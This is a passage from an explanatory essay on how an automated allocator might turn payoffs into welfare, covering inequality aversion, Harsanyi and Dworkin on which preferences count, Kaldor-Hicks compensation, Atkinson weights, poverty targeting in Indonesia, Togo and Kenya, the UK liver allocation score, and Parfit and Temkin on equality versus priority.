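A weight of 1 is within the range that Fehr and Schmidt estimated from bargaining experiments, in which people often turn down a small share of a sum of money even though both sides then get nothing. They put $\alpha$ at 1 or more for about 40 percent of people and at zero for about 30 percent. Person 2 would give up the coin for any weight above 0.21. However, a person who rejects a low offer also punishes whoever made it, so the estimates may partly reflect anger at unfair treatment. That anger would be weaker if chance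 had produced Plan A.

Other motives can compete with the dislike of inequality. A later survey by Fehr and Schmidt (2006) covers the conflict between equality and efficiency, as well as maximin preferences, which favor raising the lowest payoff. When Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) asked people to choose between simple divisions of money, concern for the group's total and the lowest payoff explained the choices better than inequality aversion did. People with only those two concerns would keep Plan A, since the proposal lowers the total and leaves the lowest payoff at 5.

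Tyran and Sausgruber (2002; journal version 2006) tested Fehr and Schmidt's model with a voting experiment in *A Little Fairness may Induce a Lot of Redistribution in Democracy*. People voted on transfers from rich to poor participants that left those with middle incomes no better or worse off. The model predicted the outcomes far better than the assumption that everyone votes for their own material interest.

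An invented example shows how a little concern for fairness can have such a large effect. Five people have payoffs of (10, 10, 6, 2, 2) coins and vote on a transfer that would change these to (8, 8, 6, 4, 4). The two rich people lose, the two poor people gain, and the person in the middle keeps 6 coins. If she cares only about money, she has no reason to vote for either side. But the transfer halves the gap between her and everyone else, so even the slightest dislike of inequality makes her vote for it, and it passes by three votes to two. If three of the five were rich, the transfer would need the vote of someone who loses money by it. In this example, a rich person would need a $\beta$ above 0.8 to vote that way, which is higher than Fehr and Schmidt estimated for anyone.

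A vote for redistribution may show very little about how much people would pay for equality, because the middle voter decides the result without losing any money. Some of Tyran and Sausgruber's rich participants voted for transfers that cost them money, which is stronger evidence that people value equality for its own sake.

### Lives saved and poverty relieved

People face similar choices when they divide medical care. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose a colon cancer screening test for a low-risk population. The budget would pay for either a cheap test for everybody, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the population, which would save 1,100. Fifty-six percent of prospective jurors, 53 percent of medical ethicists and 41 percent of experts in medical decision making chose the cheap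 test.

Misunderstanding can't easily explain this, since the question stated the number of lives saved and many specialists gave the same answer as the jurors. Yet if a lottery decided who got the better test, everyone would have the same chance of being tested, and everyone's chance of being saved would be 10 percent higher than with the cheap test. Respondents might have doubted that the lottery would be fair, or felt that a public programme should not turn half of the public away. They were also answering a hypothetical question, mostly about other people's lives.

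In *Are preferences for equity over efficiency in health care allocation*, Ubel and colleagues (2000) found that support for a cheap test over a better one that covered fewer people weakened when the cheap test couldn't reach everyone either. A general dislike of unequal coverage would not predict this, because the cheap test still covered more people. Many respondents seem to have cared specifically about leaving nobody out.

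In the field, people can disagree about what makes a division "worse". *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of choosing who should receive aid in 640 Indonesian villages. Many poor people there work informally, so the state has no reliable record of their income. Some villages used a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption based on the assets it owns. In others, residents met and ranked all households from richest to poorest. A third group combined the two methods.

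The researchers then checked the results against a survey of what households consumed, using a poverty line of two dollars a day adjusted for local prices. The formula misclassified about 30 percent of households, and the village meetings about 33 percent. Alatas and colleagues judged the difference too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. But villagers were more satisfied with the results of the meetings and made fewer complaints.

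The data did not support the suspicion that powerful villagers steered the aid to their friends. Residents seemed to have an idea of poverty that differed from low consumption. According to Alatas and colleagues, the meetings' rankings matched villagers' private rankings of one another, and people's assessments of their own position, better than they matched consumption. By the villagers' standard, the meetings could be the more accurate method. Villagers might also have been more satisfied because they had a say, whoever ended up on the list.

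Machine learning can replace the formula, but somebody must still choose what the model should predict. For a cash programme in Togo, Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. In Afghanistan, Aiken and other colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to recognize households that an aid programme had classed as extremely poor, based partly on community rankings. The model used phone data and identified these households nearly as well as surveys of consumption or wealth did. A model can therefore learn a village's idea of poverty, not only an economist's, if its designers treat the village's judgement as the right answer.

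### Which preferences should an allocator count?

An allocator that maximizes total utility must decide how to treat people's dislike of inequality. If it counts that dislike in full in the Plan A example, it keeps Plan A, whose total utility is 20.67, against 20 for the proposal. But if the weight everyone puts on having less than others rises from 1 to 1.1, Plan A's total falls to 19.13. The allocator would then choose the proposal, even though it gives people 16 fewer coins in total.

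The economist John Harsanyi argued that only people's "true" preferences should count. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished these from the preferences people show in their behaviour. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a calm state of mind. On this view, the votes for the untaxed game should not count, because the voters wanted more points and were wrong about how to get them.

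Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when the person who holds them is fully informed. He did so because he thought utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total utility, rests on goodwill towards other people. Goodwill gives us a reason to help someone get what they want, unless what they want is to hurt somebody else.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference personal if it concerns what people themselves will enjoy, and external if it concerns what others will get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts these non-swimmers' preferences, each swimmer benefits from her own wish and from other people's wishes on her behalf. Dworkin regarded this as double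 counting, which makes a person's share depend on how much others like or respect her, although utilitarianism is meant to count everybody equally. The objection applies to kind preferences as well as hostile ones, and Harsanyi later accepted that external preferences of both kinds should be left out.

These filters would have quite different effects on the cases above.

| Preference | Exclude mistakes | Exclude antisocial preferences | Exclude all external preferences |
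|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for the untaxed game | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Replacing Plan A with 5 coins each | Kept | Removed if the motive is envy | Removed |
| The middle voter's support for a transfer to the poor | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Screening everybody instead of saving 100 more lives | Kept, unless people misunderstood | Kept | Removed, except for people's interest in their own care |

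The second row shows a practical difficulty with Harsanyi's proposal. Person 2 may envy Person 1's 20 coins or may sincerely believe that nobody should get so much by luck. Both motives could produce the same $\alpha$ and the same vote, so an allocator can't use votes alone to decide which motive to exclude.

Dworkin's test doesn't require anyone to read motives, but it excludes many preferences. Without the middle voter's preference, the vote on the transfer is tied at two against two. The test would also exclude nearly everything in the surveys about donated kidneys, since respondents were judging what should happen to strangers. And personal preferences are often mixed with external ones. Someone may want her town to be more equal partly because she would find it pleasanter to live in. Dworkin thought that a democracy could not reliably separate the two kinds in people's votes. He proposed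 using rights to protect individuals against decisions that external preferences were likely to have determined, rather than screening the votes.

A broader reply to both is that filtering replaces people's judgement with the designer's, because somebody has to decide which beliefs are mistaken and which motives are antisocial. That is easy in Dal Bó and colleagues' game, because the players wanted points and the researchers could count them. It is much harder in the Indonesian villages. An official who defines poverty as low consumption would see the villagers' rankings as full of errors, and a filter built on that definition would remove their different view of poverty as if it were a mistake. Similarly, a designer who believed that only the number of lives matters would override the respondents who chose the cheaper screening test.

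Giving voters information or experience is a more respectful way to deal with mistakes, because people still make the final choice. It is also a rough test of whether a preference rests on error. Support for the untaxed game faded as people saw the results, so much of it probably came from error. Designers have less excuse for ignoring a preference that survives, as many of the medical experts' preferences did. But choosing the information also gives designers power. In Dal Bó and colleagues' second experiment, the choice between two sets of true figures moved the vote by 34 percentage points.

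An allocator whose score ignores envy and fairness still needs to account for them in its predictions. If Persons 3 and 4 resent Plan A enough to stop contributing in the next round, the total falls whether or not their resentment deserves any moral weight. Virtual players trained on real games may reproduce these reactions, so even an allocator that maximizes only coins may learn to avoid divisions that people resent.

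## How are payoffs turned into welfare?

A total in coins is easy to compute but is only a stand-in for how well people's lives go. To turn payoffs into welfare, somebody has to choose what to measure about each person and how to combine the measurements when some people gain and others lose.

### Money, preferences and well-being

If two players each receive ten coins but one must spend four on insulin, their payoffs are equal, but that player has only six coins left for everything else. Amartya Sen used cases like this to argue that people differ in how much they can do with the same income. Monetary payoffs also leave out things that people value but don't buy, such as free time. An allocator that got everybody to work twice as long might double their incomes and still leave them worse off.

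Many economists measure satisfied preferences instead. They count a person as better off with one outcome than another if she prefers it. This takes account of free time, and the allocator doesn't have to decide what is good for anyone. Preferences can rest on mistakes, as the votes for the game that paid less did, which is why Harsanyi counted only informed ones. But even an informed preference may have little to do with the person's own life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined somebody who meets a seriously ill stranger and wants her to recover. If she recovers years later and he never hears about it, he has what he wanted, but his life has gone no better. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A woman who has always been poor may have learned to want very little, so an allocator could satisfy most of her preferences with very few resources.

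Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. On one view, it is pleasant experience. Robert Nozick (1974) objected that many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that gave them pleasant illusions. Other philosophers list goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, which they think improve a life whether or not the person wants them. An allocator that followed such a list could override what people want for themselves. It would also need a way to measure friendship, so designers usually use money or choices as evidence of well-being instead.

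### When the winners could pay the losers

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Whether a change qualifies can depend on whether welfare is measured by coins or by preferences. Suppose four people have 5 coins each and move to Plan A, which pays (20, 6, 5, 5). The move is a Pareto improvement in coins, because two people gain and nobody loses any. But if the four dislike being behind as much as the people in the earlier example from Fehr and Schmidt's model, three of them would prefer to stay where they were, so the move is not a Pareto improvement when measured by preferences.

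Pareto's test also cannot settle most choices. Plan B pays (3, 9, 9, 9) and Plan C pays (7, 7, 7, 7), and a move between any two of the three plans makes somebody worse off. Most real policies have losers too. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and somebody would still be better off.

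A move from Plan C to Plan A gives Person 1 another 13 coins and costs the others 1, 2 and 2. Person 1 could hand over five coins, which would leave payoffs of (15, 7, 7, 7), a Pareto improvement on C, so the move passes the test. But the test requires only that the payment be *possible*, and if Person 1 keeps the coins, the other three are worse off. Kaldor thought that economists could judge whether a change enlarged the total, but that the decision to compensate was political. When coins can be transferred at no cost, a change passes the test exactly when it raises the total, so an allocator trained to maximize surplus applies the test implicitly.

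Sen objected to the test with a dilemma. If the winners do pay, the policy and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, so no weaker test is needed. If they don't, it is hard to see why a payment the losers never received should console them. Hicks hoped that gains and losses would spread across people over many policies, so that nearly everyone would eventually be better off. That may happen when different people lose each time, but it didn't happen under the proportional rule in the common-pool game, where a player who fell behind tended to stay behind.

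The test can even approve both a change and its reversal, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Ben has one bottle of wine, and a new policy would leave Ann with one loaf and Ben with two bottles. Both prefer a loaf and a bottle to two of the same thing. The policy passes because Ben could then give Ann a bottle, which would leave her better off than at the start and him no worse off. Repealing the policy also passes because Ann, with her two loaves back, could give one to Ben, which would leave him better off than under the policy and her no worse off.

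Analysts who apply the test usually measure gains and losses by what people would pay, and poorer people can pay less. If a new road saves a rich commuter time she values at $10 and takes from a poor commuter time he values at $4, the road passes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) explains how weights could correct for this by raising the dollar value of effects on people with lower incomes. If a dollar is worth three times as much to the poor commuter, his loss counts as $12 and the road fails. The weights require a judgement about how much a dollar is worth to different people, which Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid.

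### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a sum in 1955. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries follow expected utility theory. That is, we can give every outcome a number, the person's utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.
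- The allocator's preferences among lotteries follow the same theory.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the allocator. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the allocator prefers the first.

It follows that the allocator must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

$$W=\sum_i a_i U_i,\qquad a_i>0$$

These premises rule out any concern for how evenly utility is spread. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the only available kidney. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of 1 for her and 0 for Ben, giving it to Ben produces the reverse, and the allocator considers these outcomes equally good. A coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose there is also a treatment that would certainly give each of them a utility of 0.5. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the treatment and the toss, so the allocator must be too.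 The toss is a mixture of two equally good outcomes, so by the second premise it is as good as giving the kidney to Ann. The allocator must therefore rank the treatment, which helps both of them, no higher than giving Ann the kidney and Ben nothing.

Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the second premise with a similar case. Many people think a coin toss would be fairer than giving the kidney to Ann, even though one person still gets it and the other goes without. If an allocator prefers the toss for this reason, its preferences depend on how the outcome came about, and they violate expected utility theory unless "got it by a fair toss" counts as part of the outcome.

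The theorem also does not determine the weights. Equal weights need a further argument, and Harsanyi gave one based on how a person would choose without knowing who they will be.

Sen, in the 1970s, and John Weymark (1991) raised the deeper objection that the theorem doesn't show the sum to be a sum of *well-being*. Its utilities represent choices among lotteries. Suppose somebody is indifferent between 4 coins for certain and an even chance of 16 coins or nothing. The square root of the number of coins represents this preference, because √4 is halfway between √0 and √16. She would make the same choices whether extra coins do her less and less good, so that 16 coins improve her life only twice as much as 4, or every coin does her equal good and she just dislikes risk.

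The difference matters when the allocator must choose between (16, 0) and (4, 4) for two such people. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 4 for both divisions, so they tie. But if every coin does equal good, the first division produces twice as much well-being as the second. The allocator would then be adding up square roots of well-being, which no classical utilitarian would accept as the total. Harsanyi answered that the risks people will take to get something show how much it matters to them. This is plausible as a rough guide, but it needs an argument from outside the theorem, since some people are more timid than others about the same stakes.

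### Putting different people on one scale

A person's choices among lotteries also don't determine the zero or unit of her utility scale, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Halving all of one person's utilities would change the sum across people but not the choices those utilities represent.

With square-root utilities, the four people in the example have a total utility of 11.39 under Plan A, 10.73 under B and 10.58 under C. If we halve Person 1's utilities, the totals become 9.16, 9.87 and 9.26, so Plan B replaces Plan A as the highest. We couldn't learn from anyone's choices which set of totals is right. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that observation can't settle such comparisons and that economists who make them are expressing a value judgement.

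One common remedy gives every person's best possible outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. This treats people equally in one sense, but it ignores whether a person stands to lose a meal or a kidney. Harsanyi preferred to imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. He thought that people's basic psychology is similar enough for such comparisons to be informed guesses. Most applied work takes a third approach and assumes that everyone gets the same utility from the same income, so it would treat a player who needs insulin and one who doesn't as equally well off if they had the same income.

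Exact comparisons of people's utilities are often unnecessary. Sen showed in 1970 that rough limits on how utilities compare can be enough to rank some options. In the example, A beats B and B beats C as long as the multiplier on Person 1's utility is between about 0.76 and 1.16 and the others' multipliers stay at 1. Someone who was sure only that Person 1 gets roughly as much out of money as the others could therefore still rank all three plans.

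### How much more a coin counts for the poor

Anthony Atkinson, in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970), proposed a family of social welfare functions that makes the remaining choice explicit. If person $i$ has payoff $x_i$, welfare is

$$W_\varepsilon=\sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}\quad(\varepsilon\ne 1),\qquad W_1=\sum_i \ln x_i$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the degree of inequality aversion. An extra coin for somebody with $x$ coins adds $1/x^{\varepsilon}$ to welfare. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, every coin counts the same. When it is 1, an extra coin for somebody with 5 coins counts four times as much as one for somebody with 20, and when it is 2, sixteen times as much.

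Welfare in these units is hard to interpret, so Atkinson converted it into the payoff that would give the same welfare if everyone received it. For Plan A with an aversion of 2, the reciprocals of the four payoffs average 0.154, and one divided by 0.154 is about 6.49. By this formula, Plan A is as good as giving each of the four people about 6.49 coins.

| Inequality aversion | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
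|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 7.50 | 7.00 | A |
| 1 | 7.40 | 6.84 | 7.00 | A |
| 2 | 6.49 | 6.00 | 7.00 | C |

Plan A stays ahead until the aversion reaches about 1.36, when C overtakes it. Plan B wins the majority vote but loses to A at every level of aversion, because a coin taken from its poorest person counts heavily. Governments have used values on both sides of that threshold. The British Treasury's Green Book (2022) uses 1.3 to weight effects on people with different incomes, which would favour A. The US Office of Management and Budget recommended 1.4 in guidance from 2023, since withdrawn, which would favour C.

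A designer might use the same curve for either of two reasons. She may think that extra money does people less and less good. Or she may hold the priority view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, in which case she could use the curve even if each coin did everyone equal good. A designer who believes both should set the curve's parameter higher than either belief alone would justify.

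An allocator's choice also depends on which payoffs go into the formula. Suppose that all four people have 100 coins in savings and the designer counts these too. With an aversion of 2, the equal payoffs become about 108.7 for Plan A, 107.4 for B and 107 for C, so the allocator now chooses A. Coins from the game make little difference to people who already have plenty. Leaving out the savings would exaggerate how much the coins matter to them, but adding the same savings for everyone when some people have none would understate how much the coins matter to those without savings.

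The Atkinson family also doesn't cover every reasonable view. If people got no benefit from coins beyond the ninth, Plan A would provide 25 useful coins, B 30 and C 28, so B would be the best plan after all. With an aversion of 1 or more, any division that leaves somebody with nothing also counts as infinitely bad, so a plan that leaves one person with nothing scores the same as a plan that leaves everybody with nothing.

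### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

These choices affect anti-poverty programmes, which usually target the poorest households. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if a programme in rural Kenya instead targeted the households that would gain most from the money. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the programme.

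The charity gave about $1,000, or 75 percent of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages, according to a working paper with the same title (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022). Surveys followed 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start of the transfers. The researchers used data from 4,749 eligible households, in villages with and without the cash, to train two kinds of model. One predicted how much a household would consume without the cash, and the other predicted how much the cash would raise its consumption. Both used 16 facts that an official could easily collect, such as household size and whether the family owned livestock.

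The researchers then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. Only 26 percent of the poorest half were also in the other group. The cash raised yearly household consumption by $247 in the poorest half and by $405 in the half predicted to gain most, in dollars adjusted for local prices. But in two checks with slightly different methods, the difference between these gains was $132 and $89, and the 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. The groups differed much more clearly in how poor they were, since yearly consumption per person without the cash was about $500 in the poorest half and $910 in the other half in these checks.

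Switching transfers from the poorest half of households to the other half would favour large families over widows and small households. Households in the poorest half had 3 members on average, and 36 percent of respondents were widows. In the other half, households had 6 members on average, and 12 percent of respondents were widows. Every household got the same sum, but the other half gained more in total because more people shared each transfer. Dividing the average gain by the average household size gives about $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the other half.

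To balance need against gain, Haushofer and colleagues used a welfare function with a parameter $\alpha$, in which an extra dollar for a person who consumes $y$ counts in proportion to $e^{-\alpha y}$. They then asked which half of all households an allocator should choose if it could use predictions of both need and gain.

| $\alpha$ | Weight on a dollar for someone who consumes $505, relative to $910 | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the half predicted to gain most chosen |
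|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 435 | 96% | 29% |

So an allocator would pick almost exclusively from the poorest half only if it gave a poor person's dollar many times the weight of a slightly less poor person's. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive here unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". With more moderate values, the allocator chooses a mixture. Results were similar with the Atkinson formula, under which the allocator chose 43 percent of the poorest half with an aversion of 1, 53 percent with 2 and 64 percent with 4. To avoid negative numbers, they first added a constant to everybody's predicted consumption, which reduces the extra weight the formula gives the poor, as the savings did in the coin example.

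The value of 0.001 comes from experiments in Nairobi on how people choose among risky options. Sen and Weymark questioned this step. A person's caution about gambles is some evidence of how much an extra dollar would help her, but a charity can't use it to determine how much priority the poor deserve.

The choice of measure also mattered. On a food security index based on questions about skipped meals and going to bed hungry, the poorest half gained 0.14 and the half predicted to gain most gained 0.12, which is not a reliable difference. Food spending rose by $73 in the poorest half and by $131 in the half predicted to gain most. An allocator would therefore have little reason to pass over the poorest if it aimed to reduce hunger, but might have one if it aimed to raise food spending.

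The results also changed a good deal between versions. In the 2022 paper, an allocator with an $\alpha$ of 0.015 still chose 64 percent of its households from outside the poorest half, compared with 4 percent in the published version. A charity that had followed the earlier estimates would have passed over many poor families because of results that later changed. Even an allocator with perfect predictions could pass over people who face discrimination, because they may gain less from the same cash. Haushofer and colleagues warn that choosing those who use money most effectively could deepen existing inequalities. They suggest that the poorest may need longer or different help.

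The study analysed a past programme, which chose households by their roofs. GiveDirectly has since begun to direct some cash by expected benefit. In *Study: Giving cash to mothers cut infant deaths in half*, GiveDirectly (2025) reported that its transfers in Kenya had reduced infant deaths by 48 percent, with the largest effect when mothers received the money shortly before birth, and announced a new programme to reach more expectant mothers. The conflict between need and gain may also be smaller elsewhere. Mahmoud's *Machine Learning and Heterogeneity in Food Aid Impacts* found only a limited trade-off between the two in a randomized trial of food aid in Egypt, where the harder choice was which nutritional goal to put first.

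### Which patient gains most from a liver?

A liver can't be divided, and nobody can compensate a patient who dies waiting for one. Before 2018, the United Kingdom offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the national scheme that replaced this system for most livers from brain-dead donors. They had simulated ranking patients by expected survival without a transplant, by expected survival after one, and by a score that combined the two.

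The scheme adopted the combined score, called the Transplant Benefit Score. It is roughly the number of days a patient can expect to live over the next five years with a transplant, minus the number without one. The objective is to gain as many days of life as possible, and a day counts the same whoever lives it, so the inequality aversion in Atkinson's terms is zero.

Allen and colleagues found that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants was no worse, but the longer record is less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of adult patients on the non-emergency list who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining it was 10 to 11 percent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since. One-year survival after a transplant has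 not changed significantly. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score, because the pandemic disrupted transplants and the supply of livers also changed.

The score shifted livers from younger patients to older ones. Researchers in Edinburgh applied it to 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed. Median disease severity on the standard British scale was 56 both for patients aged 60 or over and for those aged 25 to 49, but the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

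| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |

The model predicted that older patients would die much sooner than younger ones without a transplant, while predicted survival after a transplant looked the same for both groups. Survival after a transplant could hardly look different, because the score counts only the first five years (1,826 days). This cutoff can hide large differences in how long patients live.

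| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Younger | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |

The five-year score ranks the older patient higher, although a transplant would give the younger one more than twice as many extra years. Counting extra years over a lifetime would reverse the order, but the predictions would be much less certain, and the older patient would die first. The scheme's designers used five years because they lacked longer records when it began.

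In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organizations argued that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people and that more recent data would allow a longer one. They also objected that the score counts only survival. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, had become too ill to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa. Another described an itch that made sleep almost impossible. The score recorded no loss in either case because both patients were alive.

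The charities acknowledge that it is difficult to compare quality of life between diseases, such as a year of constant itching with a year of repeated infections. But both already count the same as a year of good health in the current score. The charities also asked for independent review and a clearer explanation of the score, since patients can't tell how much weight each factor carries.

Some younger patients have received livers by another route, because hospitals still choose who gets livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 calls this a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Doctors can give these livers to patients whom the national score ranks low, so the charity wants hospitals to keep choosing until a revised scheme has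 proved fair.

The same statement describes the draft recommendations of an official review. Under them, the scheme would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. It would base priority on need and include quality of life and more clinical information. Patients could appeal, and a public tool would let people calculate scores. Basing priority on need instead of benefit would change the scheme's aim as well as its measurements, because the patient in greatest need isn't always the one who would gain most.

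NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, still offered livers through the existing scheme. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin.

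## Should the aim be equality, help for the worst off, or enough for everyone?

The official review of Britain's liver scheme would put patients in the greatest need first. Many people share that instinct, but for different reasons. Some think nobody should have less than others because of bad luck. Some think a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody whose life is going badly, whatever anyone else has. Others only want everyone to reach an acceptable minimum. Philosophers call these views equality, priority and sufficiency. The three views often support the same transfer from rich to poor, so people seldom notice which one they hold. The designer of an allocator has to know which one to follow, because each calls for a different score.

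### What should be equal?

Amartya Sen pointed out in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that people who are equal in one respect are usually unequal in others. Equal payouts leave the player who must spend four coins on insulin with less to live on than the other player. To leave both with eight coins, the allocator would have to pay the player who needs insulin 12 coins and the other player 8.

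Equalizing utility instead of money can change the division a great deal. Sen had earlier imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility as somebody else from any given income. Suppose the two share ten coins, and utility otherwise grows with the square root of income. An allocator that maximizes total utility gives the disabled person 2 coins and the other person 8, because the other person gets more utility from the same income. An allocator that equalizes utility gives the disabled person 8 and the other person 2. Sen wasn't satisfied with equal utility either, partly because people in bad circumstances learn to want little. He proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do, such as eat properly, move about and take part in community life.

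Ronald Dworkin raised another objection to equal welfare in *What Is Equality?* (1981). Someone who teaches himself to enjoy only rare wine needs more money than his neighbours to be equally happy, and it is hard to see why they should pay for it. Dworkin wanted to equalize resources instead, and he illustrated this with a group of shipwreck survivors. Each gets the same number of clamshells and bids for the things on their island, until nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. If one survivor then works long hours and another prefers to rest, the difference in their incomes is fair, since either could have made the other's choice. Illness and lack of talent are different because nobody chooses them. Dworkin suggested asking how much insurance people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risks, and using taxes to pay out roughly that much. The liberal egalitarian rule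 in the vote experiments, which paid people according to the fraction of their endowment they gave, is a crude version of the same idea.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes a line of thought that attributes more and more of a person's position to luck rather than choice. If manna falls from the sky and more of it lands on some people than on others, the lucky ones have done nothing to deserve more. If people have to farm, and work equally hard on soils of different quality, the difference in their harvests is still luck. If the soil is the same but some farmers were born with more talent, that is luck too. Many egalitarians don't count differences in effort as luck. But the ability to make an effort may itself be an inborn talent, and some would also count a dislike of hard work as bad luck.

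Parfit adds that if the lucky don't deserve their advantage, they have no principled objection to redistribution, but it doesn't follow that the result should be equal. A utilitarian could accept every step of this reasoning and still divide the manna in whatever way produced the largest total benefit.

Compensating people only for bad luck is also difficult in practice, because a benefit office can see that a claimant has no job but not how far this was her choice. Elizabeth Anderson (1999) objected that an allocator that tried to do this would have to pry into people's failings, and might abandon an uninsured driver who crashed through carelessness. She thought the point of equality was for people to live together without some dominating or looking down on others. No division of coins can guarantee that, although a very unequal one can make it harder.

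### Is equality worth anything if nobody gains?

Parfit separates two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object only to injustice in how people treat one another, so they don't object to an inequality that nobody caused or could have prevented.

He tests these views on a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. In one version, half of the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it. The average is higher in the first version, and neither group knows that the other exists, so the gap causes no envy and gives nobody power over anyone. A telic egalitarian can still prefer the second version, but a deontic egalitarian has no grounds to, because nobody has done anything wrong.

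The distinction can also matter in more ordinary cases. Parfit imagines that we are about to hand out equal shares when a gust of wind scatters the goods unequally among the recipients. If we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to collect the goods and start again, because favouritism didn't cause the inequality.

The main objection to the telic view is that it implies there is something good about levelling down. If half of a population is blind and the sighted half then loses its sight in a way that helps nobody, one inequality has disappeared, so telic egalitarians must say that this is an improvement in one respect. They don't have to recommend it, because nearly all of them also care about how well off people are, and the loss of sight matters far more to them than the gain in equality. But critics object that it isn't an improvement in any respect.

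(A transplant would be a different matter. Parfit imagines that everyone is born as one of a pair of twins, one sighted and one blind, and that surgeons always move one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He was inclined to think this justified, since it would give sight to people who would otherwise have none.)

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection's force to a general principle he calls the Slogan. According to it, one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse in some respect *for someone*. Levelling down is better for no one, so by this principle it can't be better in any way. The argument is valid, but Temkin thinks the principle is false, and he gives two main counterexamples.

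The first example is an afterlife in which the most vicious sinners fare better than the saints. Compared with an afterlife in which everyone gets what they deserve, the sinners are better off and the saints are no worse off, so it is worse for nobody. Most people would still find something bad about it. In the other example, which Temkin takes from Parfit, a generation can either have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Different children would be born in each case, and those born under the wasteful policy would have worse lives than the others. That policy seems worse, even though it isn't worse for the children born under it, who would never have existed otherwise.

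Temkin also reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that is a problem for anyone who gives up equality in favour of priority for this reason. If the same benefit could go to either a badly off person or a well-off one, believers in priority say that giving it to the badly off person leads to a better outcome than giving it to the well-off person. So they too think that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people benefit.

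Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, answers that the levelling-down objection never needed the Slogan. We may accept that some things, such as keeping a promise, are good without being good for anyone, and still find it hard to believe that universal blindness is one of them. This seems right. Temkin has shown that egalitarians aren't making a mistake in logic, so the dispute now depends on a direct judgement about cases like the blind population. Temkin judges that equality "matters some" even there, while Parfit finds this very hard to believe, though not absurd.

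Egalitarians can also limit how much equality matters. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 100; half at 100 and half at 200; and half at 70 and half at 200. Those he calls moderate egalitarians rank the second above the first, because half the people gain and nobody loses. But they may rank the third below the first, although its average is 35 units higher. A strong egalitarian might prefer the first to both others. Supporters of the deontic view can instead say that we have a reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the people who have less.

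### Priority without comparison

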